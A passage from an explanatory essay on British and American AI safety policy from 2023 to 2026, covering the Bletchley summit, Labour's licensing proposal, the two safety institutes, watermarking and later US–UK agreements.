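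People who feared that AI could cause human extinction were pleased at first. When the extinction statement appeared, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. The Campaign for AI Safety, a group seeking a halt to large-scale AI development, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the safety community's efforts were "bearing some fruit", and added, "Now, let's go all the way to a moratorium!" The group was responding to Sunak's earlier remarks, not to the press conference. It was also running a student competition to draft a moratorium treaty. Later in June it was preparing a submission on the British white paper, which contained nothing like a moratorium.

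Mowshowitz was more doubtful by the middle of the month. In *AI #16* (2023) he welcomed Britain's effort and saw obvious advantages in London, DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge. But he presumed that most of the £100 million for the new taskforce would go on making models more capable, because the proposal began with "foundation model infrastructure". The safety work he could find seemed to be "almost entirely mundane safety", his term for preventing harms short of extinction. He called this "a very bad sign", though not a conclusive one so early, and feared that Britain would respond to a warning about extinction by holding a conference and investing in AI.

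Luccioni thought that existential risk was crowding out present harms, and Mowshowitz thought the opposite. She was judging a press release that named many frontier companies, while he was judging a budget. Both could be partly right in June 2023, because the government talked about catastrophe in its announcements while its existing policy dealt mostly with ordinary uses of AI.

In a comment that AI #15 reproduced, the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone was glad that extreme risks were getting more attention but disheartened that the quarrel between the two camps was getting worse. She thought both camps could push together for closer oversight of AI companies. Mowshowitz replied that such a coalition was worth joining only if it also made extinction less likely.

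After Matt Clifford, the taskforce adviser, discussed the dangers of AI in an interview, The Times ran the headline "Two years to save the world, says AI adviser". Clifford protested that the headline did not reflect his view. According to his account, which appears in AI #15, he had said that nobody knew when AI would become smarter than people, and that two years was at the extreme early end of experts' predictions.

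AI #16 relayed a CNN report on a survey from that month, in which 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years. A person who puts the chance at one in a hundred could honestly agree that it "could". Mowshowitz also complained that a question on whether the risk was overstated did not specify who was overstating it. The respondents were business leaders, so their answers do not show what British or American voters thought.

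### Labour's licensing proposal

At home Sunak faced a different complaint, that he was neglecting domestic law. In the week of the visit, the opposition Labour Party called the government's AI strategy, barely two months old, "already out of date". Lucy Powell, its shadow culture secretary, proposed that developers should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. A body at arm's length from ministers could issue the licences, much as regulators already control medicines and nuclear power. Powell told the Guardian, in remarks relayed by Fox News, that her real concern was "the lack of any regulation of the large language models" on which many other tools depend.

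This directly challenged the white paper, which proposed regulating uses of AI and leaving the underlying models mostly alone. Powell wanted to control how companies built the models. Sunak's summit had a similar focus, the risks of frontier systems. By calling it, he had more or less accepted that the most capable models needed separate attention, but he was not proposing a British law to regulate them.

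Powell did not defend the idea well. In the Spectator column *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, Hardman described a BBC radio interview in which Sarah Montague asked why Labour had said so little about AI before, and whether Sunak was already doing what Powell wanted. Powell answered that Sunak had come to the subject "quite late in the day". Asked how licensing would work, she said, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework", and proposed a group of experts to draw up guardrails. She added that she had tried ChatGPT, but it would not write jokes about the Conservative Party. Hardman thought it unfair to single Powell out, since most MPs knew just as little, and called AI "the new 3D printing of politics", something politicians mention to seem up to date.

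Specialists also disagreed about whether licensing was a good policy. According to AI #16, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought that licensing would be impossible to enforce, would stifle competition and would make the risks worse by concentrating power. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the GovAI piece on China, supported licences for training frontier models if they applied only to the leading developers. Mowshowitz objected that a rule nobody could enforce would hardly stifle anyone. But licensing could still burden the companies that comply, even if others evade it. One of his readers compared this to opiates, where tighter rules cut legal use and drove some people to illegal suppliers. Heim's narrower proposal avoids part of this problem as long as only a few large companies can train frontier models.

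Asked on 13 June about the summit, Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, agreed with the government that AI mattered a great deal to Britain, but told Computer Weekly that the country was "nowhere near where we need to be" on regulation. He said Britain had piecemeal rules for fields such as medicine, law and finance, but no overarching framework. He did not mention licences in that answer.

Labour's plans later became more specific and somewhat milder. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* reported that Peter Kyle, the shadow science secretary, would require frontier developers to report, rather than seek permission for, plans to train models above a certain capability, to test the models under independent oversight and to keep them secure. After Labour won power, the King's Speech of July 2024 promised only to "seek to establish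 the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and Bond wrote in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the party's overall approach "remains unclear". The law firm Pinsent Masons has since reported on a push by some parliamentarians to ban superintelligent AI, which goes well beyond Powell's position.

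## What the governments committed to, and what they did

The UK government's *The Atlantic Declaration* is nine pages long, and less than one page is about AI. It has five parts: critical technologies; economic security; digital policy; clean energy; and defence, health and space. AI first appears in a list of technologies, beside quantum computing and synthetic biology, and later has a paragraph under digital policy. In both passages, the governments promise to speed up cooperation on AI, with a focus on its "safe and responsible development".

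The United States made a more precise promise about the summit. It welcomed Sunak's plan and committed "to attend at a high level". The two governments also listed the bodies already working on AI, from the UN to the G7's Hiroshima process. They recognised "the need to go further" but did not say how much further or in what direction.

They also intended to launch a collaboration on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without seeing the personal details in it. One technique, federated learning, trains a model at each hospital or bank that holds records and shares only the adjustments to the model. Another adds random noise to results so that nobody can trace them back to an individual. In *The Atlantic Declaration*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, Jones noted that the two countries had only just announced the winners of a joint prize in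 this field, and that the details of the new collaboration were "not yet clear". The collaboration looks like a continuation of existing work under a more ambitious name.

Senior officials from the White House and Downing Street were to meet twice a year. These talks covered the whole plan, including battery minerals and spacecraft. The governments reserved no time for AI and did not have to publish anything, so outsiders have little evidence of whether they kept the promise.

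The AI passage omits several things the leaders discussed at the podium. It does not mention watermarks, elections, disinformation, extinction or a global AI regulator. Biden's digression about China has a counterpart elsewhere in the document, where the United States said it was developing controls on outbound investment in sensitive technologies.

Nothing in the AI passage looks legally binding. The declaration has no clause on its own legal force, but its verbs are typical of a political statement ("intend", "welcome", "recognise"), and the governments attached no penalties, no procedure for disputes and no money for AI. Even where the text says "commits to attend", the US government could have broken the promise and faced only some embarrassment.

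### The Bletchley summit

The United States kept that promise by sending Vice President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to the summit in Britain on 1–2 November 2023. Biden had made no commitment to attend, and did not. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader there besides Sunak. GZERO Media (2023) also lists the UN secretary-general, the president of the European Commission and China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, among those who attended.

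In June, Sunak's office had spoken of "like-minded countries", which left open whether China would be invited to the AI Safety Summit. A Chinese delegation did attend, and Sunak told the delegates, "Some said, we shouldn't even invite China." He said those people had been wrong, and that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

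On the second day, the like-minded countries still met in a smaller group to discuss testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China. China therefore signed the general statement about risk but had no part in the more practical agreement on testing.

That general statement was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on the first day. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, in models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They thought these risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted. They were most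 worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

This is stronger than anything in the Atlantic Declaration, and getting both the US and China to sign it was an achievement. It doesn't go as far as the extinction statement, since it never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". The practical promises are modest. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but required nothing of them. GZERO Media called the agreement "more of a statement of intent than anything with teeth".

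Sunak also announced that governments and companies would work together on testing models before release, and that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, would chair an international report on the science. The report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and in June Sunak had also treated climate diplomacy as an example to follow. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

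In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) put this package at "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Gill was less hopeful about what would come next, writing that other countries were already taking over and that Britain's ambitions to lead had been "humoured as much as embraced".

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Sunak had expected France to host one the same year, but it was held in February 2025. India hosted another in February 2026. The organisers dropped "safety" from the titles of all three, which were called the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

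Sunak had announced the summit the evening before, so it did not come out of the Washington visit. The visit added American backing, through a written promise to attend and Biden's public expression of faith in Britain. It's reasonable to guess that this made other governments more willing to come. Bloomberg, however, said Sunak's need to ask for Biden's support showed that Britain was the junior partner.

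### Whether Washington undercut Sunak

The timing of the American announcements showed the same thing more clearly. In the last week of October, Sunak said Britain would set up the "world's first AI safety institute". On Monday 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. That Wednesday, as the summit opened, Raimondo announced an American safety institute, and Harris gave a speech on US policy away from the conference, where it would get more press attention.

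Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive". Raimondo had told delegates that "we will compete as nations", which made the suspicion harder to dismiss.

Both governments denied any tension. A British official said Washington had disclosed its plans for an institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

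These replies are convincing against the idea that Washington ambushed Britain. They are less convincing against Menon's complaint that the Americans drew attention away from Sunak, because the Americans could have done that even after giving full notice. Harris's team was pleased with the coverage of her speech.

The executive order was also the more substantial policy. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make companies working on advanced models notify the government and share information about their safety tests. Critics quoted by GZERO Media disagreed about whether the order went too far. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regretted that it did not prohibit harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement, while Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center worried about scrutiny of small and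 open-source companies.

The order came after the press conference but probably did not result from it. The United States had said in the Atlantic Declaration that it was already "undertaking a process" to deal with AI comprehensively, so British officials knew in June that some action was coming. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Britain had no comparable law. Sunak said before the summit that countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate", and his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, confirmed that no AI bill was planned for the coming session of Parliament. Sunak argued that a government had to understand what the models could do before it could regulate them, which is a fair reason to begin with testing.

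### The two safety institutes

The promise of cooperation produced the most in testing. The British institute also had its origins before Sunak's visit to Washington, in the taskforce he had discussed with company heads in May 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would put that taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, "on a permanent footing".

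On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed an agreement between the two institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, share information as far as laws and contracts allowed, and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The agreement was far more definite than the Atlantic Declaration, but it was still a list of intentions.

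In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. Such tests depended on the companies granting access, and neither institute could block a release.

The agreement puts into practice the cooperation on AI safety that Sunak announced in June 2023. But the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presents it as "following through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit", which was held later, at Bletchley.

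In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as AI being used for cyberattacks or helping people make weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The change in purpose is visible in the texts the governments signed. In 2024 the institutes had "shared objectives on AI safety". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, from September 2025, describes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", and the word "safety" does not appear in its section on AI. Some of the work continued, including staff exchanges and efforts to understand the most advanced models.

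The British institute still collaborates on this kind of work. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes plans to share information on frontier risks and coordinate evaluations with Canada, whose institute has kept "safety" in its name.

### The global regulator

Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator, but governments did not create one in London or anywhere else. The signatories at Bletchley promised to work through "existing international fora" and future summits, which left little room for a new agency. The British institute is sometimes the closest equivalent, but it differs from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly in its access. IAEA inspectors work under treaties that oblige countries to let them in, whereas Sunak could only welcome the companies' agreement to give Britain "privileged access" to their models.

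Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has taken up a milder version of the idea. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. He told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with the expertise of the AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute gives Burnham a more concrete argument than Sunak made in 2023, when he cited the size of Britain's industry and the quality of its research.

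Burnham wants a single set of global principles and standards, which would not need an inspectorate. The US government may not accept even that. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham set out the plan at the UN on 22 September, hours after Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Trump has also called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX", though Burnham noted that the president acknowledged some of the risks.

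### Watermarks

The Atlantic Declaration did not include Biden's hope for watermarks "on everything", but the idea continued to feature in policy. In an image or a recording, a watermark is a pattern of changes too small for people to notice but regular enough for software to detect. In text, the generating program slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. The text reads normally, but a detector with the key can check whether those words appear more often than expected by chance.

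The expert PBS consulted on the day of the press conference reasonably doubted that watermarks would be effective. Someone can paraphrase a marked text, or crop and compress a marked image, until the pattern is too weak to detect. Watermarking also requires the system's maker to cooperate. A foreign government spreading disinformation, the danger Laura Barrón-López had asked Sunak about, could use a model that adds no mark, so the absence of a watermark is not evidence that a person made the content.

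On 21 July 2023, six weeks after the press conference, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to develop watermarks or other ways of tracing the origin of AI-generated sound and images. The commitment left out text, so it was already narrower than the "everything" mentioned at the press conference. In October, Biden's executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop watermarking standards, as GZERO Media reported. Trump later revoked the order, including that instruction.

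Biden's remark in June was probably an early sign of this work, since the companies' pledges followed so soon. It had no visible effect on British policy. The strongest rules have come from China and the EU. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires providers to start marking synthetic output in August 2026 so that machines can detect it.

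### US–UK agreements since 2025

The September 2025 memorandum, known as the Technology Prosperity Deal, was the most ambitious successor to the Atlantic Declaration. Trump and Keir Starmer, by then prime minister, signed it at Chequers during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and its AI section is mainly about joint research, data centres, exports and "pro-innovation" policy. The governments stated in the text that it creates no legally binding obligations and commits nobody to spend money, which they had left unsaid in 2023.

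They also tied the AI memorandum to trade. It would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement, and within three months Washington had suspended the memorandum. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported the British account that the Americans wanted concessions in areas outside the technology partnership. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) mentioned frustration over rules on food and industrial goods. Trade had also affected Sunak's approach in 2023, when he promoted AI partly because a trade deal was out of reach.

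Talks restarted in February 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival in October as only partial. Disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules remained, and companies had abandoned some investments announced with the deal.

In September 2026, under Burnham and Trump, the two countries announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure. It brings together a taskforce in the British Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the British government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. The headline of the official announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives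 global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), gave equal prominence to a weapon fired from an undersea drone. The partnership has little to do with what Sunak meant by AI safety.

Washington's closest thing to guardrails now is a September 2026 accord between the White House and American companies. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed that by the end of the month it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Among other things, the controls are meant to ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", a concern similar to the worry about AI "getting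 out of hand" that Biden relayed in 2023.

The accord is voluntary, like the pledges of July 2023. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it "nonbinding". Five of the six companies had also signed Biden's version: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2023, and Nvidia that September. Outside auditors and fixed dates make the new promises easier to check, and the first deadline is less than four weeks away.
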